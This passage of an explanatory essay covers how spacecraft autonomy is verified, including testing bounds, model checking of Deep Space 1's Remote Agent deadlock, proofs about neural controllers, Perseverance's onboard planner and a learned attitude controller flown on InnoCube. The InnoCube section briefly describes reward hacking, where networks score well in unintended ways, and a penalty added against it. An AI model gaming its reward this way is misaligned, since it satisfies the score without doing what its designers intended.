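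Aircraft certification can supplement limited testing with evidence from early service, an option mostly unavailable for a silent spacecraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) points out that an aircraft type may make a hundred million flights or more, after perhaps a thousand test flights. At first, certifiers need only enough confidence for six months of flights with a small fleet. Those months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger one.

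This works because people can ground the fleet if something goes wrong. Once a ten-year silence has begun, nobody can interrupt it after a bad first year. A project could still use the idea beforehand by trying silences of a week, a month and a year while it can interrupt them, as Rosetta's team did with a week of hibernation. These trials would take up mission time, and they would not reveal a fault that takes more than a year to develop.

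### Redundancy, proof and simpler designs

Redundancy lowers the reliability each unit needs. If a craft can survive on either of two identical units that fail independently, each can have a 10% chance of failing in ten years and the pair will still meet the 1% target. The testing needed falls from 2,980 years to 284. Assuming independence is often reasonable for hardware failures when engineers keep the units and their power supplies separate, but two copies of the same program will make the same mistake.

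Some designers therefore have separate teams write different versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

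Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every developer. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million inputs, but they do so once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Separate versions still help, but engineers cannot tell how much without measuring joint failures. If joint failures are rare enough to be acceptable, measuring them takes as long as testing the whole system.

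A mathematical proof can also give an assessor a reason to raise *P*. On the conservative calculation, raising it from 50% to 90% would reduce the testing needed by about 238 years. But a proof can contain errors, and it applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such records, an assessor has little basis for deciding how much a proof should raise *P*.

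Simpler designs are easier to test and to prove correct. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing a system from the start so that engineers can analyse it, with few interacting parts and simple failure patterns. Designers can also put the critical functions in a small separate program and require less reliability from the rest. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s limited reliance on safety software by never letting designers assume it would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can demonstrate that level with about 30,000 independent, failure-free trials, and separate safety equipment has to cover the remaining risk.

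The number of test trials a spacecraft needs is proportional to the number of critical decisions it makes, so removing 90% of those decisions cuts the testing by 90%. It also makes the craft less able to deal with surprises, unless the removed decisions were unnecessary. But Littlewood and Strigini observed that designers who moved a function into software to make it more reliable often used the new flexibility to add features, which made the design harder to check.

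## Can mathematical proof find what testing misses?

A test shows what software does in one situation, whereas a proof can cover every situation that a description of the software allows. In May 1999 an AI system called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, then stopped partway through its task because of an error that more than 300 hours of ground testing had missed. Two years earlier, an exhaustive mathematical search had found an error of the same form elsewhere in the program, but nobody had run the search on the code that failed.

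### The Remote Agent

Deep Space 1 left Earth in October 1998 to test new technologies. Controllers normally write a detailed, timed list of commands for each thing a spacecraft does. With the Remote Agent, they sent goals, and the software worked out the commands itself. *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* (Smith, Millar and colleagues, 1999) describes the Remote Agent as the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft.

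The Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner turned goals into a flexible schedule. An executive broke the schedule into commands, sent them and checked that they worked. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared the craft's readings with a model of how its parts behave, inferred what had failed and recommended a recovery.

Engineers simulated a fault by making the camera's switch appear to be stuck on. The planner scheduled the camera to switch off, but the executive could not complete that step, so it abandoned the plan and requested another. The planner then produced a plan that left the camera on.

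The team had prepared a 12-hour trial and a six-day one, but in March 1999 the project asked for changes, and the team compressed the work into two days. The Remote Agent had to photograph asteroids for navigation, run the probe's ion engine for about 12 hours and cope with simulated failures. The team left the "stuck" switch in place throughout so that the Remote Agent couldn't turn the camera off, because the project was worried about the thermal effects. A single command, from the ground or from the craft's fault protection, could shut the experiment down.

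### A pyramid of tests

Smith and colleagues considered it infeasible to test every path through the software, because the Remote Agent had to respond to an immense number of situations. The most realistic test equipment was also scarce and ran no faster than real time. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one such testbed. The team therefore ran most tests on its simplest equipment.

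| Equipment | What it reproduced | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulators | The craft's responses in outline, at up to seven times real speed | About 200 variations of the planner's goals and starting state, hundreds of failures and 20 whole-system scenarios |
| Intermediate testbed | A flight-type processor with the project's official simulators | Six scenarios with likely or serious faults |
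| Best testbeds | Flight computers and some spare flight hardware | Fault-free scenarios, timing, and the craft's health and safety |

Nayak and colleagues report that over 800 bugs were found and fixed in six months on the simple simulators. Another account of the project gives a total of 100–200 over 18 months, so the two totals probably cover different things. According to both accounts, the simple equipment exposed most of the problems.

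The planner's tests covered every pair of values of its main settings. They found many bugs but missed a problem that depended on three timings at once: how long the engine took to start, when the next navigation session began, and how long the craft took to turn. If each timing had ten possible values, 100 well-chosen tests could cover every pair but only a tenth of the 1,000 three-way combinations. The testers had also assumed that turns lasted at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour.

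By then it was too late to redo the whole test programme. The team worked out 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, ran 88 tests around them and found two more bugs. It also learned that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, and prepared a procedure for that case.

As the flight approached, the team became reluctant to fix bugs, because each fix produced a program that nobody had fully tested. A review board turned down 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. Where it could, the team chose a flight plan that avoided a bug instead of fixing it.

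### Two tasks that wait for each other

The executive ran many tasks on one processor, which switched between them. The timing of each switch varies from run to run and testers do not control it, so a program can pass the same test a thousand times and then fail it. Model checking automatically searches every state that a model of the software can reach, including those that testing may miss.

Suppose two tasks, A and B, pass work back and forth. Each checks for a message from the other. If it finds one, it starts work. Otherwise, it goes to sleep until one arrives. When a task works, it clears the message it received and sends one to the other task, which wakes up if it is asleep.

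At any moment a task is checking, about to sleep, asleep or working, and it either has a message or does not. That makes eight conditions for each task and 64 for the pair. Suppose that A starts out working, B is checking and there are no messages. A model checker lists every state that one step by either task could produce, then every state one step from those, and continues until it finds no new ones. Here it reaches 27 of the 64. In two of them both tasks are asleep and neither can ever move again, which programmers call a deadlock. The checker also reports a route to it:

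1. B checks for a message, finds none and decides to sleep.
2. Before B falls asleep, the processor switches to A, which finishes its work and sends B a message. B is still awake, so the message wakes nobody.
3. A checks for a message, finds none and goes to sleep.
4. B acts on its earlier decision and goes to sleep with the message unread.

In a test, this happens only if the processor switches tasks in the tiny gap between B's decision and its sleep. The model checker examines that switch along with all the others. Programmers can remove the gap by making the check and the sleep a single uninterruptible step, known as a critical section. The search then reaches only ten states, and neither deadlock is among them, which proves that neither can occur in this small model.

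### What the search found before flight

In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used a model checker called SPIN on the core of the executive (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*). SPIN could not process Lisp, the executive's programming language, so the group rewrote about 3,000 lines by hand as a 500-line model with only a few tasks. The rewriting took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and finished within 20 seconds.

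The group checked two properties. Tasks used locks to reserve parts of the craft, so that one task could not turn a camera off while another was using it, and the first property was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The second concerned a condition that fails unexpectedly while tasks depend on it, such as a camera losing power. In the notation of temporal logic it reads

□(condition broken → ◇ tasks informed)

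where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Whenever a condition breaks, every task that relies on it must sooner or later find out and stop.

The group found five errors using SPIN. One violated the rule about locks, three violated the rule about broken conditions, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The executive's programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise. One of the errors was in a monitoring task that checked for changes on the craft and slept if there were none. If a change came after the check but before the sleep, the task missed it. The group suggested a critical section to prevent this.

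### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took over Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. The team was briefly alarmed because the planner followed a different search path to its first plan than it had in ground tests. The spacecraft's file of asteroid targets turned out to differ from the copy used on the ground, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem.

At about seven the next morning, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine when it should have. The craft was healthy, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. Controllers sent it simple commands to gather information and then ended the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives met. By late afternoon the team had found the cause. Two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for a signal from the other, because the code lacked a critical section between a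 check and a sleep.

After 300 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of a failure in the first 20 hours of flight could still be as high as 18% under the failure-free testing bound, even if the software switched between tasks in flight just as it had on the ground.

The team quickly wrote a correction, but the project refused to send it because it had not been tested enough and the same deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur in a short run. The team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario in about ten hours overnight to cover the remaining objectives. When the craft ran it on 21 May, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, and the Remote Agent correctly called off the engine start. It completed the rest of the scenario, and the experiment met all its objectives.

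If the craft had been out of contact with the ground, the executive would have stayed stuck and the engine might have kept running. The craft's fault protection could shut the Remote Agent down, but might not have done so while everything else was working normally. A timer that restarted the executive when it stopped making progress would probably have cleared the deadlock even if no one knew the cause, but the error would have remained in the program.

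The Ames group then tested whether its methods could have caught the error. It obtained the source code on a Friday without being told where the fault was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who did not know what their colleagues suspected, built a model of those lines, and by Sunday morning a model checker had reported the deadlock. But the group already knew that the failure involved an exchange between the planner and the executive, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that experienced people can find such errors with a model checker than that a model checker can find them on its own.

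Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 work did not prevent the failure. The work was meant to evaluate the method, so the group was not asked to check the whole executive and lacked the resources to do so. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after that work had ended. Manually searching the new code for the pattern found in 1997 might have caught the error.

### What the proof leaves out

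The Ames group used judgement to simplify the Lisp code into a model, and did not prove that the model kept all the code's errors. This mattered little for finding bugs, because the group could check each reported error against the original code, and all five were real. But if SPIN had found no errors in the model, the Lisp code could still have contained errors that the model left out.

A model can also contain errors that the code lacks. In the weekend experiment, the group limited the number of states by resetting a signal counter to zero after every third signal. If exactly three signals arrived between two of a task's checks, the counter would appear unchanged in the model but would have risen by three in the real program. The group later built a tool that replaced such counters with true-or-false facts, like whether two counters were equal, and automatically calculated how each program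 step affected those facts. This avoids mistakes in simplifying by hand, but someone still has to choose the facts, and if they choose badly, the simplified program is too crude to prove anything.

A proof also needs a model of the software's surroundings. A proof about the executive that assumed correct reports from the engine software would not have covered the missing confirmation on 21 May. DART's faulty navigation software could have been proved correct if the proof assumed perfect velocity readings, as DART's simulator did.

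SPIN checks for deadlocks by default, but people have to think of most other properties and write them down. For example, a proof that software survives any single fault would not have covered STEREO-B's double failure.

Even with a good model and the right properties, the search may be too large to finish. Each task in the small example had eight conditions, so ten such tasks have about 1.07 billion combinations (8¹⁰). Adding a single 32-bit counter multiplies that by 4.3 billion. Model checkers save work by ignoring differences in the order of steps that cannot affect the result, but this problem, known as state explosion, has lasted as long as the method. Ed Clarke, one of the pioneers of model checking, called a talk "My 27-year Quest to Overcome the State Explosion Problem" (NASA conference proceedings, 2009).

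### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network that steers a spacecraft takes in measurements such as position and speed and produces commands such as thrust. These measurements can take any value within a range, so nobody can list all the states one by one. One common method, reachability analysis, tracks whole ranges of values:

1. Start with a box that contains every position and speed the craft might have.
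2. Calculate limits on every command the network could give for states in that box.
3. Combine those limits with the equations of motion to get a new box, which contains every state the craft could be in one time step later.
4. Repeat. The craft is safe if no box touches a forbidden region, and it succeeds if one of the boxes lies entirely inside the goal.

The boxes are always somewhat too large, because an exact calculation would take too long. If each step made the box 5% too wide, it would be about seven times too wide after 40 steps. For a box covering four measurements, the volume would be about 2,460 times too large. Such a box can overlap a forbidden region that the craft would never enter, and the analysis then can't establish whether the craft is safe. Splitting the box into smaller ones reduces the error but multiplies the computation.

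*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a faster way of deciding what to split and compares it with five other tools on 12 standard problems. The property is true in eight of the problems, and the new tool proved it in six, including one about controlling a spacecraft's orientation. That proof took 3.5 seconds to compute and covered six measurements over three seconds of flight, in 30 steps of a tenth of a second. At that step length, covering a silence as long as Rosetta's would take more than 800 million steps.

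None of the tools could complete a proof for the spacecraft docking problem, although it is much simpler than a real docking. The problem runs for 40 steps and describes the craft with four numbers, a position and a speed in each of two directions. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the standard set-up as a 12 kg craft and one-second steps, so the proof would have covered only 40 seconds. A three-dimensional docking in which the craft also turns needs 13 numbers to describe its state. A grid with 50 values for each number would have about 1.2 × 10²² points (50¹³).

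Some proofs avoid the time limit with a certificate, a formula that gives every state a score. Suppose the score starts at 10 or less, falls by at least 0.1 at every step and cannot go below zero until the craft docks. The craft must then dock within about 100 steps. If every crash state scores more than 10, the craft can never crash on the way. Engineers only have to show that the score falls in a single step from any allowed state, and the result holds for as long as the craft flies.

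*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes work by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Stanford researchers on proofs for a two-dimensional docking network, to find out whether they could verify it directly instead of relying on a separate program to keep it safe. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that certificates could guarantee that a network both docks and stays safe in a problem of this kind, while reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee. A proof of safety was worth having because simulations had shown that even small networks learned to dock reliably, but even large ones did not reliably stay safe. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports this result from 4,000 random runs for each network design.

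Other work checks the network alone, without following the craft's motion. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates limits on how likely a network is to satisfy a rule. One of its examples is a rocket-landing network with nine inputs and 100 internal units. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. One rule requires the network to correct the rocket when it is tilted by 6 to 20 degrees and certain other readings point the same way. The network could satisfy this rule every time and the rocket could still miss the landing platform, because the rule applies to single commands and not to the path they produce together.

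*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) states that proof methods for neural networks remain "limited to small state spaces and short time horizons". The team, led from the Aerospace Corporation, relied on staged testing and onboard monitoring for the network it flew in orbit. Benchmark results support both limits for current tools, although certificates can remove the limit on time horizon for small enough problems.

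Engineers can also choose a controller because they can prove something about it. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a computer search for spacecraft control laws in which each law must come with a certificate. A separate checker examines the certificate, so the search can be as complicated as its designers like without anyone having to trust it. The search looks for the strongest guarantee, such as the shortest guaranteed docking time or the largest set of orientations from which control is certain to work. These guarantees hold only under a stated model of the craft, and a change that improves a control law's performance can invalidate its certificate. Engineers might accept a faster law without a proof for a craft that people can correct, but they have more reason to keep the slower, proven law when the craft will be out of contact for a long time.

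## Can a decision tree keep an onboard system to approved actions?

Proofs and tests become harder as a system gains more ways to act, so engineers can make checking easier by limiting its choices. A decision tree does this by listing the situations a craft may meet at each decision point and giving an approved action for each. A correctly built tree can guarantee that the craft takes only approved actions, but not that those actions work. The craft may also meet a situation that the tree doesn't cover.

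### Three ways to limit choice

Fixed rules, such as those in fault protection, give an onboard system the least freedom, and planning software gives it the most. Branching plans fall between the two. People on the ground prepare a main plan and alternatives, and the spacecraft follows the branch that matches what happens.

| Method | What the craft can choose | What a reviewer can check | What is hard to check |
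|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Whether a condition holds | Each condition and its response | Rules that interfere with each other |
| Branching plan | Which prepared branch to follow | Every path, if there are few enough | Outcomes missing from the plan |
| Planner | Any sequence within the constraints | The constraints, the search method and a sample of schedules | Schedules that nobody has seen |

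Even fixed rules can take a lot of checking. *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, reports that NASA's Space Launch System, a rocket designed to carry crews beyond Earth orbit, has more than 200 fault-management algorithms and more than 1,600 failure scenarios. That makes at least 320,000 pairs of algorithm and scenario. Engineers tested each algorithm, then asked whether the rocket was better off with it. For the algorithms that abort a flight, they estimated how many crew losses each would prevent and compared that with the risk of a false alarm, which would end a mission unnecessarily.

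### How fast a tree grows

Suppose that a craft has ten decision points, and that the activity before each can succeed, fail, run late or not start. With four outcomes at each point, the number of paths is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

A reviewer who spent one minute on each path, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years to review them all. An eleventh decision point would quadruple the work.

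Engineers can shrink the tree by merging branches that lead to the same state. Suppose that the right action depends only on whether the battery is low, medium or high and whether the craft has stored its sample. That gives six possible states. The first decision point has one starting state and four outcomes. Each of the other nine has at most six states with four outcomes each, so the number of cases to check is at most

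4 + 9 × (6 × 4) = 220

The same reviewer could finish in under four hours. Ten more decision points would add only 240 cases but would multiply the number of separate paths by about a million.

Merging works only if the recorded state includes everything about the past that can affect what happens next. On Spirit, a directory's memory use depended on how many files it had once held, so a tree that recorded only the current number of files would have left out something that mattered. Engineers can add a missing fact to the state, but only if they know it matters, and each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states.

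Rounding can cause a similar error. Suppose "medium" means a charge of 40–70% and an activity uses five percentage points. A battery at 68% stays medium after the activity, but one at 42% becomes low. If the tree includes only the first result, the craft can seem to repeat the activity forever without running down its battery. It is safer to include both results or assume the lowest charge in the range, but the tree may then forbid activities for which the battery has enough charge.

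### Europa Clipper's recovery timetable

Faults can also happen between decision points. NASA designed Europa Clipper to make repeated flybys of Jupiter's moon Europa, through radiation that could reset its main computer. A 2018 plan had about 40 flybys of about four hours each, at least 14 days apart. A radio signal takes about an hour and a half to travel to Earth and back, so a craft that went into safe mode during a flyby would probably lose most of the time left in it.

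Schaffer, Chien and Ferguson, in *Validation of Fault-Tolerant Plans for Europa Clipper*, describe an alternative. Controllers would send up a recovery timetable with the main plan. For each time in the flyby, the timetable would list the state each instrument should be in after a reset. Recovery would then take four steps:

1. The computer resets and restarts. The craft misses any command in the main plan that falls due before step 4.
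2. Fault protection restores the functions that keep the craft safe, such as heating and control of its orientation.
3. The software looks up the current time in the timetable and puts the instruments into the listed states.
4. The main plan resumes.

The mission had also studied letting the spacecraft plan its own recovery. A prepared timetable would be less flexible, but people could check and approve it in advance.

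The timetable is in effect a heavily merged decision tree, since the response depends mostly on the time and not on earlier events. This was too simple in one trial, where a radar had to finish starting up before it could load its settings. If a reset interrupted the startup, the timetable could not go straight to loading. The fix was to check whether the radar had started and, if not, start it first.

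A four-hour flyby lasts 14,400 seconds, and a single reset could begin during any one of them. The team built a prototype checker that inserted an imaginary reset at selected times, predicted how the rest of the plan would run and looked for broken constraints. If two neighbouring times gave different results, the checker tested times between them until it found where the result changed.

In another trial, a planned magnetometer collected data at a high rate near Europa and then switched to a low rate. The timetable copied the main plan exactly. The checker found that a reset around the time of the switch could leave the magnetometer at the high rate for too long and overflow its memory. Scheduling the switch slightly earlier in the timetable solved the problem. A similar shift caused a problem for the radar, which ran its own built-in program during the flyby. After a late reset, the timetable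 would have switched the radar off before that program ended, so the shift had to be removed. Both timetables had looked reasonable, which is a good reason to search a branching plan by computer as well as read it.

These trials showed that the method could find errors, but they did not validate a real flight plan. The team had exaggerated the memory limit to create problems for the checker to find, and its model left out the instruments' self-protection during a reset. The prototype also treated every moment between two neighbouring safe times as safe. With tests ten minutes apart, a two-minute dangerous period would have only a one in five chance of containing a test.

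Schaffer and colleagues did not study flybys with more than one reset. With times counted in whole seconds, two resets could occur in about 104 million combinations. The mission handled such cases with a simple rule that a second fault in the same flyby would send the craft into safe mode.

### Perseverance's planner

For more than two years after NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, controllers sent it step-by-step instructions with fixed times. They had to leave generous margins because they could not predict exactly how long an activity would take or how cold the rover would be. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the earlier Curiosity rover in which activities took 28% less time than planned on average.

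On 5 October 2023, software called the On Board Planner took over scheduling Perseverance's activities. It is a search program, unlike the generative AI model that planned a route for the rover in December 2025 (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Controllers now send a list of activities with priorities and constraints. In an example from JPL (2025), a drive must come after a set of scientific observations and before the rover's next pictures. It also needs heated motors and cannot overlap with a radio pass.

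The planner schedules activities in order of priority, putting each one in a slot that satisfies the constraints and never revising an earlier choice. This method can miss the best schedule, but it suits a slow processor that the planner shares with other flight software. The planner also sets when the rover sleeps and when its heaters run. If an activity fails, or ends much earlier or later than expected, the planner makes a new schedule.

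*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that Perseverance revises its schedule 16 times a day on average. Even if each revision had only two possible outcomes, one day would have 65,536 possible paths and a two-day plan would have about 4.3 billion. Nobody could approve every path individually, so the team checked the planner in other ways.

Part of the team's work was to prove that the search always finishes, since otherwise the rover could be left without a schedule. Chien (2025) explains in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the team showed every part of the algorithm had a limited amount of work to do, and replaced one open-ended calculation of heating times with a table. The team also gave up some performance to make the software easier to verify. For example, a method for adjusting how far ahead the planner committed would have made rescheduling more effective, but the team kept a fixed setting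 because the gain did not justify the extra complexity and testing.

The main test campaign covered 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests. The team found and resolved 57 anomalies, some by correcting the software and others with workarounds such as new rules for controllers. Several critical anomalies involved heating. Unlike a team preparing a craft for launch, the testers could draw on more than a year of operations on Mars and rerun real plans with the planner in charge.

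One group of tests shows that the exact wording of a constraint can change which activities run. Suppose activity D follows activity C, but an earlier activity runs late and leaves no time for C. D never runs if controllers wrote that C must have "finished", but it still runs if they wrote "finished or not scheduled". Either result could be right, because a photograph of a drill hole is useless if the rover never drilled, while a weather reading may still be worth taking. The planner obeys the constraint in both cases, so only a person who knows the purpose of the activities can tell whether the constraint is correct.

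Controllers can also preview how a plan may run because the ground and onboard schedulers use the same core algorithm, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020). The preview's accuracy depends on its assumptions about temperatures and how long activities will take.

By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans over 656 Martian days, and no anomaly had forced controllers to go back to fixed sequences. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity, paper finds* (2026) reports that the planner raised science productivity by more than 10%. In an earlier informal analysis, Chien estimated that optional activities, which run only if the rover has resources to spare, added about 7.7% to the planned ones. The two figures probably measure different things. Chien sees a bigger benefit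 in the rover needing fewer days just to recharge, which lets it finish its main science sooner. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also reports that idle time has fallen significantly.

This record is weaker evidence about how the planner would perform during long silences. If serious problems occur at a constant rate, 656 days without a forced return to fixed sequences show with 95% confidence only that they occur no more than about once every 219 days on average. The average plan also covered less than two days, so controllers regularly gave the planner new instructions based on what had just happened. When Mars passed behind the Sun in November 2023, soon after the planner was introduced, controllers went back to fixed sequences for about three weeks, so the planner was not in charge during that long silence.

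### Automated flight termination

Onboard rules are also used to decide whether to destroy a rocket that goes off course during launch, a decision that safety staff on the ground used to make. Such a rocket may endanger people below in less time than a person needs to react. Prokop and colleagues describe the automated system on SpaceX's Falcon 9, which first flew as the rocket's primary termination system on 19 February 2017.

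The system tracks the rocket with its own sensors and applies rules that engineers configure for each mission, based on the types of rule that human safety staff already used. A rule might require destroying the rocket if its predicted impact point crosses a line around a populated area. Two redundant units run the software, and either can destroy the rocket. The design must also prevent any single fault from triggering destruction by accident.

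The required reliability was 99.9% with 95% confidence. Before relying on the system, SpaceX ran it in shadow mode on 13 Falcon 9 flights, where it processed live data but could not act. Thirteen successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of failure is at most about 21%. Meeting the requirement would take 2,995 successes without a failure. Flights that stay on course also test only for false alarms, not whether the system would destroy a rocket that strayed. Most of the evidence therefore had to come from ground tests, analysis and experience with the rules human operators had used.

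Fixed rules suited this problem unusually well because the software had only two options, continue or destroy, and needed to choose between them for only a few minutes. Each launch also provides new evidence, and people can correct the rules or stop launching if something looks wrong. A probe that will be out of contact for ten years has none of these advantages.

### Approved actions can still do harm

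The result of an action depends on the real condition of the craft, which its software can only estimate. Let *x* be the real condition and *x̂* the estimate. The tree selects an action *a*(*x̂*), and the result is

*f*(*a*(*x̂*), *x*)

Reviewers approve an action because its result would be acceptable if the craft's actual situation, *x*, matched its estimate, *x̂*. If the estimate is wrong, the result may be unacceptable. If a craft identifies its situation correctly 99% of the time and makes ten independent decisions, the chance that it acts on at least one wrong estimate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, even though every action is on the approved list.

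DART, which followed a fixed sequence, and STEREO-B both took approved actions based on wrong estimates. A stricter list of actions would have helped only if it had banned thruster firings or gyroscopes that the craft needed at other times. An independent measurement that could expose the wrong estimate would have protected them better.

Designers can also choose actions that do little harm if the estimate is wrong. A craft that turns on a heater too early usually wastes some power and can turn the heater off again, but it cannot undo releasing a parachute or using up its fuel. Reviewers should therefore spend more time on a few branches that lead to irreversible actions than on hundreds that lead to actions the craft can easily reverse.

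### When a default branch is enough

The usual way to handle unforeseen situations is to add a last branch that applies whenever no other branch does, so that every possible reading leads to an approved action. On most spacecraft, this last branch triggers safe mode. Europa Clipper's rule for a second fault similarly covers millions of combinations without anyone having to examine each one.

A default works especially well when the function it replaces is optional. Spirit and its twin Opportunity each carried a system called DIMES that estimated sideways speed during landing from photographs of the ground, so that rockets could correct it. The requirements allowed less than a 0.1% chance of a wrong estimate but up to a 10% chance of no estimate. If DIMES could not produce a reliable estimate, it gave none, and the lander continued as it would have without the system. This default meant that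 DIMES would rarely make a landing more dangerous, though a strong crosswind could still push the lander beyond what its airbags could withstand.

For a default to protect the whole craft, the software has to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, and the craft has to survive in the default state. Let *u* be the chance of a dangerous situation that nobody foresaw, *d* the chance that the software recognises it as unfamiliar, and *h* the chance that the default then saves the craft. The remaining risk is

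*u*(1 − *dh*)

With invented values of 5% for *u*, 80% for *d* and 90% for *h*, the remaining risk is 1.4%. Recognizing an unforeseen fault is often the harder part, because it can look like a familiar one, as STEREO-B's false gyroscope readings probably did. Designers can raise *d* by making the software quicker to treat a reading as strange, but it will then abandon good plans more often.

Some situations have no safe default. Arrival at a planet is one, as Akatsuki showed, and landing is another, because a lander cannot pause halfway down. Near another object, drifting may be as dangerous as steering, and backing away works only if the craft has correctly located the object. In these cases every branch carries a serious risk, and engineers can only choose the one most likely to succeed.

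The right default also depends on how long contact is lost. If contact never returns, safe mode only preserves the hardware, so the default must eventually restart some useful work. Voyager 2's backup mission did this for one foreseen failure. A general default would have to choose work the craft can still do after a fault nobody predicted, and engineers would have to check those choices as carefully as the main plan.

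## Can a learned controller be tested on the ground and guarded in flight?

A neural network has no explicit branches of logic for a reviewer to check and approve, and so far engineers can prove properties of one only for small problems. They have to rely on ground tests before launch and, in flight, on a runtime guard, which is a simpler onboard program that blocks, changes or replaces unsafe commands. Teams at the University of Würzburg and the Aerospace Corporation have each used a trained network to point a small satellite in orbit, and both networks worked. But the tests in orbit were short, and many guards respond to a problem by leaving the spacecraft to wait for help from the ground.

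### Learning to point a satellite

Many satellites turn using reaction wheels. When a motor spins a wheel one way, the satellite turns the other way. A conventional controller calculates the torque for each wheel from a formula with a few settings, which an engineer tunes. In reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the formula and improves by trial and error in a simulator, where each action earns a score called a reward.

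Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe how the Würzburg team trained its network. The training repeated a short cycle:

1. The simulator gave the network 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rotation rate and the wheel speeds, both now and one second earlier.
2. The network returned three numbers, a torque command for each wheel.
3. The simulator moved the satellite forward by one second and calculated the reward.
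4. After a batch of these steps, the training program adjusted the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

The last stage of training took a billion steps, equal to nearly 32 years of flight. But each practice run lasted 100 seconds, so the training did not cover problems that build up over hours.

The reward takes the place of a written requirement. It was highest when the spacecraft pointed within about 1 degree of the target and hardly rotated. Moving closer to the target brought a smaller reward, and moving away or rotating faster than 10 degrees a second brought a penalty. Networks sometimes score well in ways their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. The team was concerned that this network would drive the wheels hard in one direction and then the other, so they added a penalty for abrupt changes in its commands.

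Networks usually perform well in situations similar to those in their training and badly outside that range. If the simulator differs from the real satellite, a network can therefore score well in training and fail in orbit. To reduce this risk, the Würzburg team varied the simulated satellite from run to run. For example, it changed the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis and made the sensors 20% noisier than in laboratory measurements. This protects against errors in the properties engineers think to vary, but not against effects the simulator leaves out.

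### The Würzburg test

The team flew its network on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025. The first test took place on 30 October 2025, during a pass over a ground station. The network turned InnoCube to its target direction in 114 seconds and then held it within 1 degree for more than four and a half minutes. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) gives the same date and calls the test a world first. An earlier European project had planned something similar but tested full control by a network only in simulation and on the ground.

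Operators had tightened the satellite's safety limits after launch, so the team trained the network further and flew the new version in December. The real satellite differed from the simulated one in several ways.

| What the simulator left out or assumed | What happened in orbit |
|---|---|
| No delay when the wheels switch on | Each wheel ignored commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds |
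| No trouble at low wheel speeds | A wheel sometimes failed to respond for several seconds |
| No sudden errors in measured wheel speed | Readings jumped by as much as 185 revolutions a minute |
| Two sets of magnetic coils to cancel the satellite's own magnetism | Only one set was available |

The network handled all of these, but more slowly than in simulation. In seven turns on 17 December, InnoCube took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 seconds when the team simulated the same turns. This is evidence that the network can tolerate faults that were absent from its training. A 20-second delay did little harm on these turns, but it could be serious for a craft about to collide with something.

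Djebko and colleagues report that all 15 turns with the final network reached the target. By the testing bound, this gives 95% confidence only that the chance of failure is at most about 18%. Safety and power limits kept each run to at most 15 minutes.

The satellite also estimated its pointing accuracy using only gyroscopes, which measure rotation but not absolute direction. If a gyroscope had an unnoticed error of 0.01 degrees a second, the satellite would be 9 degrees off after 15 minutes, but its telemetry could still show a pointing error of zero. The results are therefore good evidence about how the network drives the wheels but weaker evidence about where the satellite pointed.

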